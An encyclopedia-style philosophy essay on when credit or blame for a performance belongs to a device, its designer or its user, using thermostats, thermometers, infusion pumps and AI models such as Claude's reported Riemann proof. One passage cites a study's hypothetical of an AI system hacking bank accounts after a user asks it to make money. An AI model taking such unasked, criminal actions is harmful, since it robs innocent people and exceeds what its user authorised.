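# Credit and Blame for Machines: When a Performance Belongs to the Device, and When an AI System Can Be Said to Act

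## What does it mean to credit or blame something for a performance?

The study of credit and blame for machines asks when a success or failure belongs to a device itself, and when it belongs to the people who designed or used it. Philosophers have mostly studied this question for people, asking what makes a hit the archer's own or a harm somebody's fault. Owners, engineers and courts face it for devices. They say that a watch keeps good time or that the brakes caused a crash, and with capable artificial intelligence (AI) they have begun to say that a program proved a theorem. These claims are worded alike but differ greatly in strength.

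A performance is something a person, organ or device does that we can judge against an aim. An archer shoots to hit the target, a heart beats to move blood, and a thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a room at a set temperature. The heart and the thermostat intend nothing, so "aim" here does not imply a mind.

On the standard definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* sets it out, an artifact is something a person intentionally makes by modifying some material for a purpose. Wood shavings are not artifacts, because the carver did not set out to make them. A stick thrown for a dog is not one either, because nobody has altered it, and scraps of paper torn up for no reason don't count because they have no purpose. Some philosophers count software as an artifact even though it is intangible. A trained AI model also fits the definition, since a company sets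 out to make it and has uses in mind for it. But the training process settles most of the details, and some of what the model can do may be unintended, like the shavings.

The category of artifacts has no sharp boundary. People who walk daily from the kitchen to the vegetable garden may wear a path exactly like one that somebody trod out deliberately, and it seems odd to call only the deliberate path an artifact. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concluded from such gradual cases that no useful theoretical definition of "artifact" is possible. The rough definition is adequate here because thermostats and AI models are clearly artifacts.

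### Four claims about a cold room

Suppose that a family wakes to find the living room at 14 degrees, and someone says that the thermostat is to blame. The remark could carry any of four claims:

- The device caused the result: its working was part of why the room went cold.
- The device performed badly: it fell short of the aim by which people judge thermostats.
- The device acted: it did something, as opposed to merely undergoing events or passing them on.
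- The device is answerable: others can demand reasons from it, and it is open to the consequences of having acted wrongly.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose someone turned the dial to 14 the night before to save fuel, and forgot. The thermostat kept the boiler off until the air had cooled to 14 degrees, then held the room at that temperature. The room is cold because of how the thermostat worked, even though it worked perfectly. *Causal Blame*, by the philosopher Eugene Chislenko, gives real examples of the same pattern. Authorities blamed Hurricane Katrina for five deaths, and a headline blamed algae for a green Olympic diving pool, though neither the hurricane nor the algae had malfunctioned.

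If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but its sensor has drifted and reads 20 when the air is at 14, the boiler stays off. The thermostat has performed badly, but it doesn't follow that it acted. A heart with an irregular beat also performs badly, and nobody thinks the heart has done something in the way the patient does when she skips her pills. Theories of agency differ on what more an action requires, but on all of them, the fact that a mechanism worked poorly isn't enough to show that it acted.

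Someone can act without being answerable for the act. A two-year-old who turns the dial down because she likes the click has acted, and the cold room is her doing, but no sensible parent demands that she justify herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers generally take very young children and non-human animals to lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires. Such agents are exempt from blame because one cannot reasonably demand better of them. An excuse, by contrast, clears a responsible agent of blame on a particular occasion. A house guest who turns the dial because she believes it dims the lights is an ordinary responsible adult, but she is excused because she had no reason to expect a cold room. If a machine ever acts, we will need to ask both whether it is the kind of thing that can answer for anything and whether it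 has an excuse this time.

A later claim on the list can also be true when an earlier one is false. When the gas supply fails, a thermostat with a drifting sensor performs badly but makes no difference to the room's temperature. An agent can be answerable for a performance that was excellent of its kind, as an assassin is for an expert shot.

### Designer, user and device

When a room is cold, the blame could fall on the designer, the user or the device, and the same three are candidates for credit when it is warm. "Designer" is shorthand for everyone who specifies, builds, trains or sells the device. The user sets it to work and chooses what to ask of it. If the manufacturer saved money on a sensor that it knew would drift, most people will blame the designer. If the householder hung a coat over the thermostat, they will blame the user. The device becomes a candidate for blame when the design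 was sound and nobody misused it, but this particular unit wore out early.

The designer of an AI system is usually a company that trained a model, and the user is whoever typed the request. Often another business comes between them by building the model into a product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how people and technical components share tasks in such systems, which makes it harder to identify who or what is responsible when something goes wrong. Ordinary people disagree about how separate an AI system is from the company that deployed it. Some of the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) treated the system as largely independent, and others did not.

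A device can matter morally without being a candidate for blame in the full sense. Brey (2014) uses the term "moral factor" for any part of a network that has moral implications, whether a person, animal, artifact or natural object. A faulty thermostat in a frail old man's home would be a moral factor because his health may depend on it, whether or not anyone could reproach the thermostat.

### Attributability and desert

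Credit and blame can each have two senses. In the first, attributability, the result came from the performer's own workings rather than from luck or somebody else. In the second, desert, the performer merits praise or blame for the result.

The most developed account of credit as attributability comes from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities of the knower. In *The Cake Theory of Credit*, Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio describe the version held by Ernest Sosa, one of its main proponents. Sosa holds that a success is creditable to an agent, or "apt", when it is sufficiently due to the agent's competence, which is roughly a disposition to succeed in suitable circumstances. Someone who remembers the capital of Mongolia gets it right through her own abilities, so the success is creditable to her, whereas someone who guesses it correctly has a true belief only by luck.

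Giving this kind of credit does not imply moral approval. In Sosa's example of a "perfect" murder, the killer may deserve credit for a shot that is superb as a shot, even though the killing is an abominable crime. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio suggest that each domain of performance may have its own kinds of praise and blame, so that one can praise a person for a murder as a murder and still condemn him morally for it. A coach's praise for a player need not be moral either. People can therefore deserve credit or blame in senses that are not moral, though the moral sense raises most of the problems with machines.

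The philosopher J. Adam Carter suggested to Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio that we can assess the performances of lower animals in Sosa's way, even though such animals seem to fall outside responsibility altogether. They replied that they would not rule out a lower animal's being responsible for events in the attributability sense. A similar case could be made for devices. If a room is cold because the thermostat's sensor has drifted, the cold is due to the thermostat's own workings, as it would not be if someone had left a window open. It is disputed whether that is enough for credit and blame in any interesting sense.

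The philosopher Gary Watson gave the word "attributability" a more demanding meaning. In his sense, behaviour is attributable to an agent when it comes from what the agent values, and so reveals something about the agent's basic outlook. A thermostat has no values, so its behaviour could be attributable to it only in the less demanding sense. Watson contrasted attributability with accountability, in which people demand certain conduct of one another and respond adversely to those who fall short. Accountability raises questions of fairness, such as whether a wrongdoer's upbringing gave him any real chance to learn respect for the standard. These questions do not arise when one asks only where a piece of behaviour came from. Derk Pereboom rejects blame based on desert even for human beings, but would keep some blaming practices for the good they do, such as protecting potential victims.

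Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio think that one contributor to a success can get credit without reducing another's, so credit given to a device need not come off its designer's share. They reject what they call the Cake Theory, in which the agent's competence gets one slice of the responsibility for a success, everything else gets the remainder, and a bigger remainder means less credit for the agent. In one of their cases, Aino crosses Tokyo by metro to keep a promise and asks more than ten strangers for directions on the way. The strangers explain much of her success, but she deserves as much credit for keeping her word as if she had managed alone with a map. In another, two hikers who come along separately each give a man with methanol poisoning a dose of ethanol, which treats it. Neither dose would have been enough alone, but together they save his sight, and neither hiker deserves less credit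 because the other helped.

If that is right, proving that a designer deserves credit does not prove that the device deserves none. But the cases concern people helping people. A designer creates the thermostat, which is a much larger contribution than the strangers in Tokyo made by directing Aino to the right platform.

### "The brakes are to blame"

In everyday speech, people move between these senses without noticing. In a scene of Chislenko's, a forensic expert says that she blames the brakes for a crash. Her supervisor, who has noticed how late the driver braked, blames the driver. An office worker nearby adds angrily that she does too. The expert is naming a cause. The supervisor may also only be naming a cause, since an analyst can trace a crash to a driver without anger, just as she can trace it to a worn part. It is hard to tell what the office worker is doing, perhaps even for her,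 because she could be angry at the driver or at the expert over some earlier mistake.

Chislenko separates causal blame, which attributes a bad outcome to a cause, from interpersonal blame, the reaction people have when someone wrongs them. But he denies that the word "blame" is simply ambiguous, because people shift blame from a person to an object during a quarrel, and interpersonal blame typically involves focusing on a person as the cause. In another paper, he proposes that both kinds of blame are attention to something as a source of badness, so his account includes the vending machine that people curse. Brink and Nelkin (2024) separate the two more sharply. They accept that one can aptly blame the weather for a road closure, but the blame they set out to explain goes with a blameworthiness that only agents have.

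English makes it easier to slip from judging a device's performance to holding it responsible when the device fails than when it succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "to blame for" has no counterpart "to praise for". An owner who is pleased with a thermostat says that it works well, which judges only its performance, while an annoyed owner blames it, using a word that also applies to criminals.

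### What hangs on the distinctions

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps in parts of the argument where he admits he is not yet an expert.

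The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* points out that the institute's rules allow only persons to receive the money and do not mention AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute called the proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand it. The record of the work can largely settle attributability, meaning where the key steps came from, but it cannot by itself settle desert, meaning who merits a prize for them.

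Mathematicians' reactions show that judging how impressive a performance is differs from deciding who or what deserves credit for it. When OpenAI, a rival company, published an earlier advance on the same hypothesis in October, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the remark. Kontorovich was rating the performance as worthy of one of the highest honours in mathematics without saying that anyone had earned it. Eugenia Cheng doubts that Alpöge's proof is mathematics at all. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of helicopter technology and have nothing to do with mountaineering. By that comparison, the technology deserves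 plenty of credit, but for achieving a different aim.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The paper reporting the result names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, while two human mathematicians "take responsibility for its communication".

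When a performance causes harm, the division of blame determines whom a victim can turn to. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an AI system that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. The user didn't ask for anything criminal. If choosing to hack was the system's own action, there may seem to be nobody else to blame, but the people who lost their savings need someone who can repay them.

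The choice of verb can prejudge who or what deserves credit or blame. "The system decided to hack the accounts" asserts an action, while "the system failed" asserts only that it fell short of some aim. "The company failed to test the system" names a party that can give reasons. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems from mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website for these problems, objected that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done a good literature search, finding published papers that Bloom had missed, but the credit for the solutions belongs to the people who wrote those papers.

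## Why can a mechanism be judged to perform well or badly at all?

People can judge a thermostat because it works in a regular way. It takes in the temperature at its sensor, compares it with the dial setting, and switches the boiler on or off accordingly. Given the same input tomorrow, it would do the same. More generally, we can assess a thing in its own right when it has a stable way of taking in inputs, processing them and giving outputs, which this report calls the stable-mechanism condition.

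Suppose instead that a loose wire behind a wall sometimes touches its neighbour and lights the hall lamp. One evening the lamp happens to come on just as somebody walks in with her arms full of shopping. A motion sensor would have done no better that evening, but the wire has no tendency to respond to people, and nobody could predict what it would do if she came in again. With a motion sensor, we know that the lamp would have stayed off if nobody had come in and would have come on for the postman. The sensor is disposed to light the hall for people, and we can trace its success to that disposition, whereas the wire's success was a coincidence.

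A stable disposition need not produce the same result every time. Sosa (2026), in *La epistemología*, measures a disposition by its objective probability. A fair die that lands on six manifests a disposition of degree 0.17, and a coin that lands heads manifests one of degree 0.5. The disposition does not have to last either. According to Sosa's *Knowing full well* (2008), a success can be apt however fragile the competence behind it was, as long as the competence was there at the time. A thermometer whose battery will die in a minute can still deserve credit for its current reading. But there has to be a fact about what it would show now if the room were warmer or colder.

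*Thing Knowledge*, an essay on how artifacts can bear knowledge, treats an artifact's function as its reliable, regular and predictable performance, and likens it to a function in mathematics. By itself, that description also fits a thermometer whose needle has jammed at 20 degrees, because it gives the same output for every input. To explain why the thermometer is bad, we also need to include its aim, which is for the needle to match the temperature.

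The aim also determines which of a device's regularities matter. A thermostat clicks when it switches, and its casing yellows in sunlight, but we judge its performance by how well it controls the temperature. This narrow focus on function is useful for judging performance, though Vaccari and Parente (2025) object that accounts which define artifacts by their functions cover only a small part of an artifact's life. Their objection is fair when applied to a general theory of artifacts.

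### Sosa's theory of performance

Sosa devised his theory to explain why knowledge is better than a lucky guess. He treats a belief as a performance that aims at truth, and he applies the idea of performance to thermostats, hearts and a bridge that withstands a storm. Even a puppet performs well if its hinges are smooth enough for its limbs to respond to the puppeteer. We credit the puppet or the bridge, he writes, if its good performance "flows appropriately from its state and constitution". A bridge therefore gets credit if it survives because its steel is sound, but not if it survives because the storm changed course.

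A performance can get its aim from an intention or from a function. A hunter's shot aims at the deer because she intends to hit it. A heart's aim comes from its role in the body, and a thermostat's comes from its design. Sosa thinks it would be a stretch to call a puppet an agent, and he says that the aims of thermostats and hearts do not motivate them. A person, by contrast, has reasons and acts on them.

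Sosa concedes that one can almost speak of a thermostat's reasons. If somebody holds a torch near the sensor in a room that is already cool, the air conditioner comes on, and the heat at the sensor explains why, much as a false belief explains a person's mistake. He calls this talk of reasons metaphorical, "if only because" human motivation is vastly more complex. If complexity were the only difference, engineers could gradually make such talk literally true by building more complex devices, and a large AI model is already far more complex than a thermostat. The words "if only because" allow for other differences, but Sosa names none there.

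Some human behaviour is also close to the border between intentional and functional. Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, describes a driver who is deep in conversation and brakes at a red light without realising it. He counts the braking as intentional because it results from a general policy and a perception of the light. If the brakes had jammed, the driver would still have tried to stop. A car with automatic braking also combines a fixed rule with a detected obstacle, but its aim is functional because engineers installed the rule. Conscious attention can't explain the difference between the two cases, because the driver wasn't paying attention either.

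Sosa grades a performance for accuracy, adroitness and aptness, whichever kind of aim it has. A performance is accurate if it reaches its aim, adroit if it manifests the performer's competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A performance can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Sosa's example is an archer who shoots skilfully on a windy day. One gust pushes the arrow off course, and another pushes it back so that it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is adroit because the arrow left the bow at an angle and speed that would have taken it to the target in normal conditions. But it is not apt, because it would have missed without the second gust.

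These grades measure a performance only against its own aim. Sosa says that if someone draws a large circle in the sand at his feet and fires into it, the shot is accurate even though there may be no reason to want it. Someone who fires at an attacker's head and hits the shoulder has made a poor shot, but it may stop the attack and do far more good than the shot into the sand. Likewise, a smoke alarm that goes off for no reason has performed badly, even if it wakes the family in time to find a burst pipe.

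Sosa divides a complete competence into skill, shape and situation. Skill, which he elsewhere calls the "seat" of the competence, is the performer's basic constitution. An archer's skill is what years of practice have left in her brain and body. Her shape is her current condition, such as whether she is awake and sober, and her situation includes the light and the wind. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling explain in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly* why shape should be separate from skill. A drunk archer can recover her ability by sobering up, whereas she took years to acquire it, so her drunkenness is better described as a change in shape than as a loss of skill. We can divide a device's competence in the same way. A digital thermometer's sensor and circuit give it its skill, a charged battery keeps it in good shape, and its situation includes where it hangs.

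A coin toss might forecast rain correctly at a fairly stable rate, but nobody would call the coin a competent forecaster. Sosa uses "control" for the probability that an attempt will succeed, and says competence requires control above some threshold. The threshold varies between fields. An archer who hits the bull's-eye half the time from a great distance may be superb, while a thermometer that is right half the time is useless. On Sosa's view, as Buhr and colleagues report it, the norms of a field also determine which combinations of skill, shape and situation matter. Judging a mechanism therefore involves human standards as well as facts about how it works.

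The competence also has to produce the success in the right way. Pavese (2024), in *Knowledge, skills, and creditability*, imagines a good skier whose skill makes her so confident that she attempts a jump far harder than any she has tried, and lands it by luck. Her skill contributed to the success only by leading her to attempt the jump. Sosa has no formula for distinguishing successes that manifest a competence from those that merely result from one. He relies on a shared and largely unspoken sense of which cases count, which leaves room for dispute about unusual ones.

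### Four thermometers

Four thermometers hang in a room where the air is at 20 degrees, and each is meant to show the room's temperature. The first works and reads 20. The second is jammed and always reads 20. The third works, but it hangs under a lamp that warms it, so it reads 23. The fourth also works and hangs under an identical lamp, but a draught from the window cools it by exactly as much as the lamp warms it, so it reads 20.

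| Thermometer | Reading | Accurate? | Adroit? | Apt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In good order | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jammed | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Under a lamp | 23 | No | Yes | No |
| Under a lamp, in a draught | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |

The jammed thermometer is right by luck. If the room cooled to 17 degrees, it would still read 20, because its reading doesn't depend on the room's temperature. The thermometer under the lamp has the skill that the jammed one lacks, and would give the right reading on another wall. We can call its reading adroit only if we count just its skill and shape, because its bad situation means that it lacks complete competence.

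The thermometer in the draught is like the archer's shot with the two gusts. It gives a reading because its mechanism works, but the reading is correct because of the draught, and would climb to 23 if somebody shut the window. Sosa draws the same distinction for beliefs. A person may hold a true belief through competence even though the competence has nothing to do with why the belief is true.

One could challenge the verdict on the thermometer in the draught, because conditions can be suitable by luck. In a passage that Pavese quotes, Sosa says that a shot is apt as long as the wind does not in fact affect the arrow, however likely a gust was. Perhaps the lamp and the draught together give the thermometer suitable conditions, since its sensor is at 20 degrees, like the room. The best reply is that the draught is part of the reason why the thermometer is right, whereas a gust that never comes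 does not help explain why the arrow hit.

But if the manufacturer fitted a small fan that always cancelled the lamp's heat, we would treat the fan as a component and say that the thermometer with its fan reads the room's temperature aptly. The fan cools the sensor just as the draught did, but it does so dependably and is part of the thing we are judging.

The verdicts also depend on how we describe the aim. Buhr and colleagues point out that how we describe a performance determines what kind of performance we are assessing. If the aim were to show the temperature of the sensor itself, the reading of 23 from the thermometer under the lamp would be apt. The jammed thermometer would be ideal for a theatre that needed one to show 20 degrees on stage every night.

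Buhr and colleagues also discuss Sosa's case of a swimmer lost at sea who arbitrarily picks one of 360 directions, swims straight and reaches land. Sosa thinks the performance is slightly apt, because at least the swimmer did not go in circles. Buhr and colleagues object that Sosa introduced aptness precisely to exclude luck. The dispute is easier to resolve if we grade the swimming and the choice of direction separately, since holding a straight course took competence even though the swimmer had picked the right direction by luck.

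An owner who compared each reading with the true temperature only once would throw away the thermometer under the lamp and keep the jammed one, even though the first one works and the second doesn't. Whoever hung the thermometer under the lamp is to blame for its reading of 23, just as a householder who hung a coat over the thermostat would be to blame for its reading.

### Two coffee machines

In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, Linda Zagzebski criticises reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, by arguing that a good product is no better for having come from a reliable machine. In Pavese's retelling, a reliable coffee machine and one that often makes bad coffee happen to make equally excellent cups. It is hard to see why anyone drinking the coffee should care which machine made it.

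Zagzebski explains that reliability gets its value from what it produces. A reliable espresso maker is good because espresso is good, but a tap that drips reliably is not good, because dripping water isn't. The espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable source, so reliabilists have not explained why knowledge is better than mere true belief.

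She also rejects some obvious repairs. The espresso tastes no better if the machine is valuable for a reason unrelated to coffee, if it is functioning as it should, or if we give it credit for the espresso. Zagzebski concludes that we should stop thinking of beliefs as things people produce the way machines produce coffee. She thinks believing is more like acting. An act is part of the agent, and a good motive can make it better.

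Sosa (2021), in *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, accepts the point about coffee but denies that beliefs are like coffee. He regards a belief as an attempt to get something right, and holds that an attempt is better when it succeeds through competence than when it succeeds by luck. On his view, a belief is therefore like the barista's performance in making the coffee, not the coffee itself. Pavese makes this reply attractive with the example of two basketball players who score from a difficult angle, one through skill and the other by a fluke. Each basket is worth the same number of points, but we value the skilful player's action more.

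It is unclear whether this reply applies to machines. Sosa compares beliefs with what the barista does, not what the machine does, and he says his theory concerns agency and not mere process. Yet in 2008 he allowed that thermostats and bridges perform, and he wrote in the same work that apt performances are in general better than those that succeed only by luck. If that applies to machines, the reliable machine gave a better performance that morning, even though its coffee was no better.

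But it is hard to see why anyone should care about that difference for its own sake. Suppose both machines are scrapped straight after making the coffee. The owner had good reason to prefer the reliable machine when he wanted good coffee the next day too. That reason no longer applies, and no other obviously replaces it. By contrast, we would still admire the skilful basketball player's shot if she retired straight after the game. An engineer might admire the reliable machine's last performance, but much of that admiration may be for the designer.

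Zagzebski mentions the alternative of treating a process and its result as a single whole, which could be worth more than the sum of its parts. This could include machines. A collector who enjoys watching a fine old machine make a perfect espresso may value the whole this way, but the extra value for ordinary owners would still need to be explained.

Sosa could answer that a performance can be better without being more worth caring about, as with the shot into the sand. In 2026, Sosa distinguished credit in a broadly causal sense from credit that involves substantive moral or other value. The killer in his "perfect" murder deserves credit for the shot only in the causal sense. Sosa says the credit that goes with knowledge is also broadly causal, since many truths are worthless and so is knowing them.

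Machines can clearly receive credit in that causal sense, since a thermometer's reading can be correct because of the thermometer's own competence. But the more completely Sosa separates credit from value, the less his theory explains why knowledge is worth having, which is the problem Zagzebski raised. Sosa replies that much knowledge is precious for other reasons, such as knowing that someone close to us loves us. He also says that crediting people often means respecting them more than we owe to every rational being, and we don't respect a coffee machine in that way.

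The coffee example leaves out one important use of reliability, which is to give people a reason to believe an output they can't check. Anyone can taste coffee, so its source hardly matters once it is in the cup. Someone reading a thermometer often has no other way to check the temperature and must rely on knowing what kind of device it is. A reading of 20 degrees from a reliable thermometer is no more correct than the same reading from a jammed one, but it gives her a better reason to believe the room is at 20 degrees. AI outputs also differ in whether people can check them. Mathematicians who have checked every line of a proof don't need to know how reliable the model that wrote it is, but a patient who asks the model whether two drugs are safe together may have no way to check the answer.

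### The competences and virtues of AI systems

A trained language model meets the stable-mechanism condition. Training fixes a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. The system usually chooses at random according to those probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently on different occasions. It can still have dispositions, as a die does. A model that answers a certain kind of question correctly 98 times in 100 may be competent by the standards of a pub quiz but not by those of a pharmacy.

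Sosa's division into skill, shape and situation also fits a model, though not perfectly. The skill is in the weights. The model may be in worse shape if the operator has compressed it to save memory, and its situation includes the wording of the question. A long earlier conversation is harder to classify. It came from outside the model, as wind does for an archer, but it affects how the model handles everything else, as drink would affect the archer. If the model can use a search engine, we face the same choice as with the thermometer's fan, since the whole system may answer aptly when the model alone would only have guessed. If a company replaces the model but keeps the product's name, the product's earlier successes came from a different competence.

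Pavese distinguishes several kinds of reliable competence. Instincts, such as blinking at a threat, are inborn. Habits come from practice, but they persist when circumstances or goals change, as when a driver in a car with the steering wheel on the unfamiliar side reaches for the gear lever and finds the door. Skills also come from practice, but the agent actively controls their exercise. She suggests that knowledge gained by instinct alone might deserve no credit.

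A thermostat's competence is most like an instinct, since the thermostat had it when it left the factory. A model acquires its competence in training, so it is more natural to ask whether that competence is a habit or a skill. When somebody changes the details of a famous riddle, the competence looks like a habit if the model still gives the original answer, and more like a skill if the model changes its answer to suit the new details. It is disputable, though, whether the model has the kind of control that Pavese requires for skill.

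Whether an AI system can have intellectual virtues depends on what a virtue is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains that Sosa and some others count roughly any stable and reliable quality of the relevant kind as an intellectual virtue. Good eyesight is a standard example, and a model's accuracy in translation could be one too. Zagzebski also requires a disposition to have a certain motive, which she defines as an emotion that starts and directs action. On her view, intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness are based on a love of truth. An AI system that always weighed the evidence against its first answer would behave like an open-minded person, but it would be open-minded in her sense only if it valued the truth.

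Sosa also describes a higher grade of performance, which depends on judging one's own chances. He imagines a hunter, Diana, who must decide which shots to take. Her shot is "meta-apt" if its risk is appropriate and she judged that risk competently. It is "fully apt" if it is apt because of that judgement. A hunter who has been drinking and shoots on a stormy day may still hit her prey through skill if the wind happens to drop, in which case her shot is apt but not meta-apt. A hunter can also show good judgement by not shooting at all.

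Engineers can usefully build something like suspension of judgement into devices. A digital thermometer can go blank when its battery is too weak for a reliable reading, and an AI system can decline to answer questions it would probably get wrong. But Sosa thinks that suspending judgement involves an intention, perhaps an unconscious one, neither to affirm nor to deny. The thermometer has no such intention, and goes blank only because its makers designed it to. An AI system may also lack this intention when it declines to answer, even if the questions it declines closely match those it would have got wrong.

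## Is a result the work of the device, its designer or its user?

A puppet show contains several performances. A carver made the puppet, the puppet responds to its strings, and the puppeteer uses it to tell a story. Sosa's puppet can perform well even in a dreary show, because its joints move freely. Bad timing is the puppeteer's failure and doesn't affect how the joints move. A gifted puppeteer might also delight an audience with a stiff puppet by casting it as an old man.

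One performance can also be part of another within a single device. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, describe a water heater that gives off carbon monoxide, typically because a component such as a seal has failed. The heater still does its job of heating water even though the seal no longer does its own, but it has a dangerous side effect.

### One overdose, four causes

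A doctor orders a painkiller at 2.5 millilitres an hour. The order appears on the screen of an infusion pump, a device that pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. A nurse types in the rate and presses start, and the patient receives 25 millilitres an hour, ten times the right dose. This could have happened in at least four ways:

- The nurse mistyped. She read the order correctly but missed the decimal key, so she entered 25.
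- The sensor drifted. She entered 2.5, but a worn flow sensor registered only a tenth of the flow, so the pump sped up until the sensor read 2.5.
- The screen hid the decimal point. The frame covers it, so she read the order as 25 and entered 25.
- The pump was too cold. She entered 2.5 in an ambulance at minus 10 degrees, and below 5 degrees this model's sensor reads far too low.

The patient's condition would be the same each time, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere.

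| Cause | Rate in the pump's log | This pump, tested at 20 degrees | Other pumps of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyping | 25 | Accurate | Accurate, and nurses rarely enter a wrong rate |
| Drifted sensor | 2.5 | Ten times too fast | Accurate |
| Hidden decimal point | 25 | Accurate | Accurate, but nurses often enter a wrong rate |
| Cold | 2.5 | Accurate | Accurate at 20 degrees, too fast in the cold |

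If the nurse mistyped, her performance failed. The pump's job was to deliver the rate she entered, and it delivered exactly 25 millilitres an hour, so in Sosa's terms its delivery was apt, even though it hurt the patient. The designers are open to criticism if they never included a dose check to warn of such a high rate. If they did include one, the investigator should enter 25 on another pump of the same model. If that pump gives a warning, the check on the first one failed, and both the nurse and the pump performed badly.

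Investigators can't tell from the log alone whether the nurse mistyped or couldn't see the decimal point, since in both cases the order was for 2.5 and she entered 25. A hospital that read only the log would blame her either way. Somebody has to look at the screen from where she stood and find out whether other nurses make the same mistake with this model but not when they read orders on paper. If they do, she copied what she saw, and the failure was the designers'.

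Whether the pump with the hidden decimal point also performed badly depends on what we compare it with. According to Floridi and colleagues, an artifact "dysfunctions" when it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect for its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if other guns of that type miss as often. Similarly, this pump does not dysfunction as an example of its model, but it is poor compared with infusion pumps in general. Repairing this one unit would not solve the problem, because every pump of the model has the same frame and the manufacturer would have to recall them all.

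The drifted sensor is the clearest case of a failure by the device itself, because the nurse did everything right and other pumps of the same design work. But one test may not be enough to show such a failure. Floridi and colleagues point out that whether a device is dysfunctional depends on what it can do rather than on a single performance. A missile in perfect order may miss its target, while a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth will usually start the car and fails only when the gap lines up with the flywheel. An investigator who suspects an intermittent fault has to repeat the test many times.

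Several performances may also fail together. If the hospital's technicians skipped the yearly calibration that would have revealed the drift, they performed badly too. Their failure explains why nobody noticed the pump's fault, but the pump was still faulty.

### Use plans and misuse

The pump that fails in the cold ambulance is not broken and would work perfectly in a warm ward. The idea of a use plan, which the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed with colleagues, explains why this failure differs from that of a drifted sensor. A use plan specifies what a person must do with an artifact to reach the goal it serves. Franssen points out in *The normativity of artefacts* (2006) that the plan also includes, openly or tacitly, the circumstances and abilities that success requires. An electric drill needs a live socket, and a chainsaw needs a user with enough strength and training.

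An artifact that fails when these conditions are missing has not malfunctioned. A clinical thermometer can't measure an oven's temperature, but that doesn't make it a bad thermometer. Franssen thinks it would be odd even to say that an empty disposable lighter malfunctions, since everyone understood from the start that it would run out.

Misuse is a departure from the use plan. But users can rarely work out the plan by examining the device. A nurse, for example, can't see from the outside of a pump that its sensor misreads the flow below 5 degrees. *Knowledge of artefact functions* (2006) argues that people learn what artifacts are for mainly from the testimony of others. The phrase "improper use" has meaning because designers tell users how they ought to use an artifact. Designers therefore seem to have a duty to communicate the plan, because users can't fairly be expected to follow instructions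 nobody gave them.

Whether the crew or the manufacturer is responsible for the failure in the ambulance therefore depends partly on what the manufacturer told its customers. If it printed the temperature limit on the casing and the crew had learned about it in training, the crew misused the pump. If the limit appeared only in an internal test report, the crew followed the plan they had, and the manufacturer failed to tell them about the limit. If the limit was in small print deep in the manual, people could reasonably disagree. A sales brochure that recommended the pump for winter rescue work would count heavily against the manufacturer, whatever the manual said.

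Departing from a plan is not always wrong. Franssen mentions a burnt-out iron that works well as a paperweight. The ambulance crew might have known the pump's limit and used it anyway because the patient was in agony and they had no other pump. That would be misuse in the technical sense, but perhaps also the right decision. Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, says that norms of use can help people assign responsibility. These norms are a starting point, and the law adds further rules.

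The makers of general-purpose AI systems find it harder to set out a use plan. A company that advertises a model as able to help with anything has given users a very broad plan, and it can't easily say that asking the model about medicines is misuse. The company may also tell users to check important answers. Following that advice takes ability, as following the instructions for a chainsaw does, and many people who ask about medicines don't know enough to check the answers.

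### Why software is a hard case

We could blame this particular pump for its drifted sensor because other pumps of the same model worked. Copies of a program don't differ in that way, since they all contain the same instructions and don't wear out. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because it can't be less reliable than other copies unless the hardware is at fault. If a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, mistranslates a correct program, they attribute the failure to the compiler.

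They imagine a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but by mistake writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7. They say the program has not malfunctioned, because its code specifies addition and every copy will do the same. The mistake is the programmer's. They also give a real case from 2008, when an update to the game EVE Online included a file called boot.ini, the same name the computer's operating system used for its start-up file. Several thousand computers would not start, although no copy of the update was defective compared with the others.

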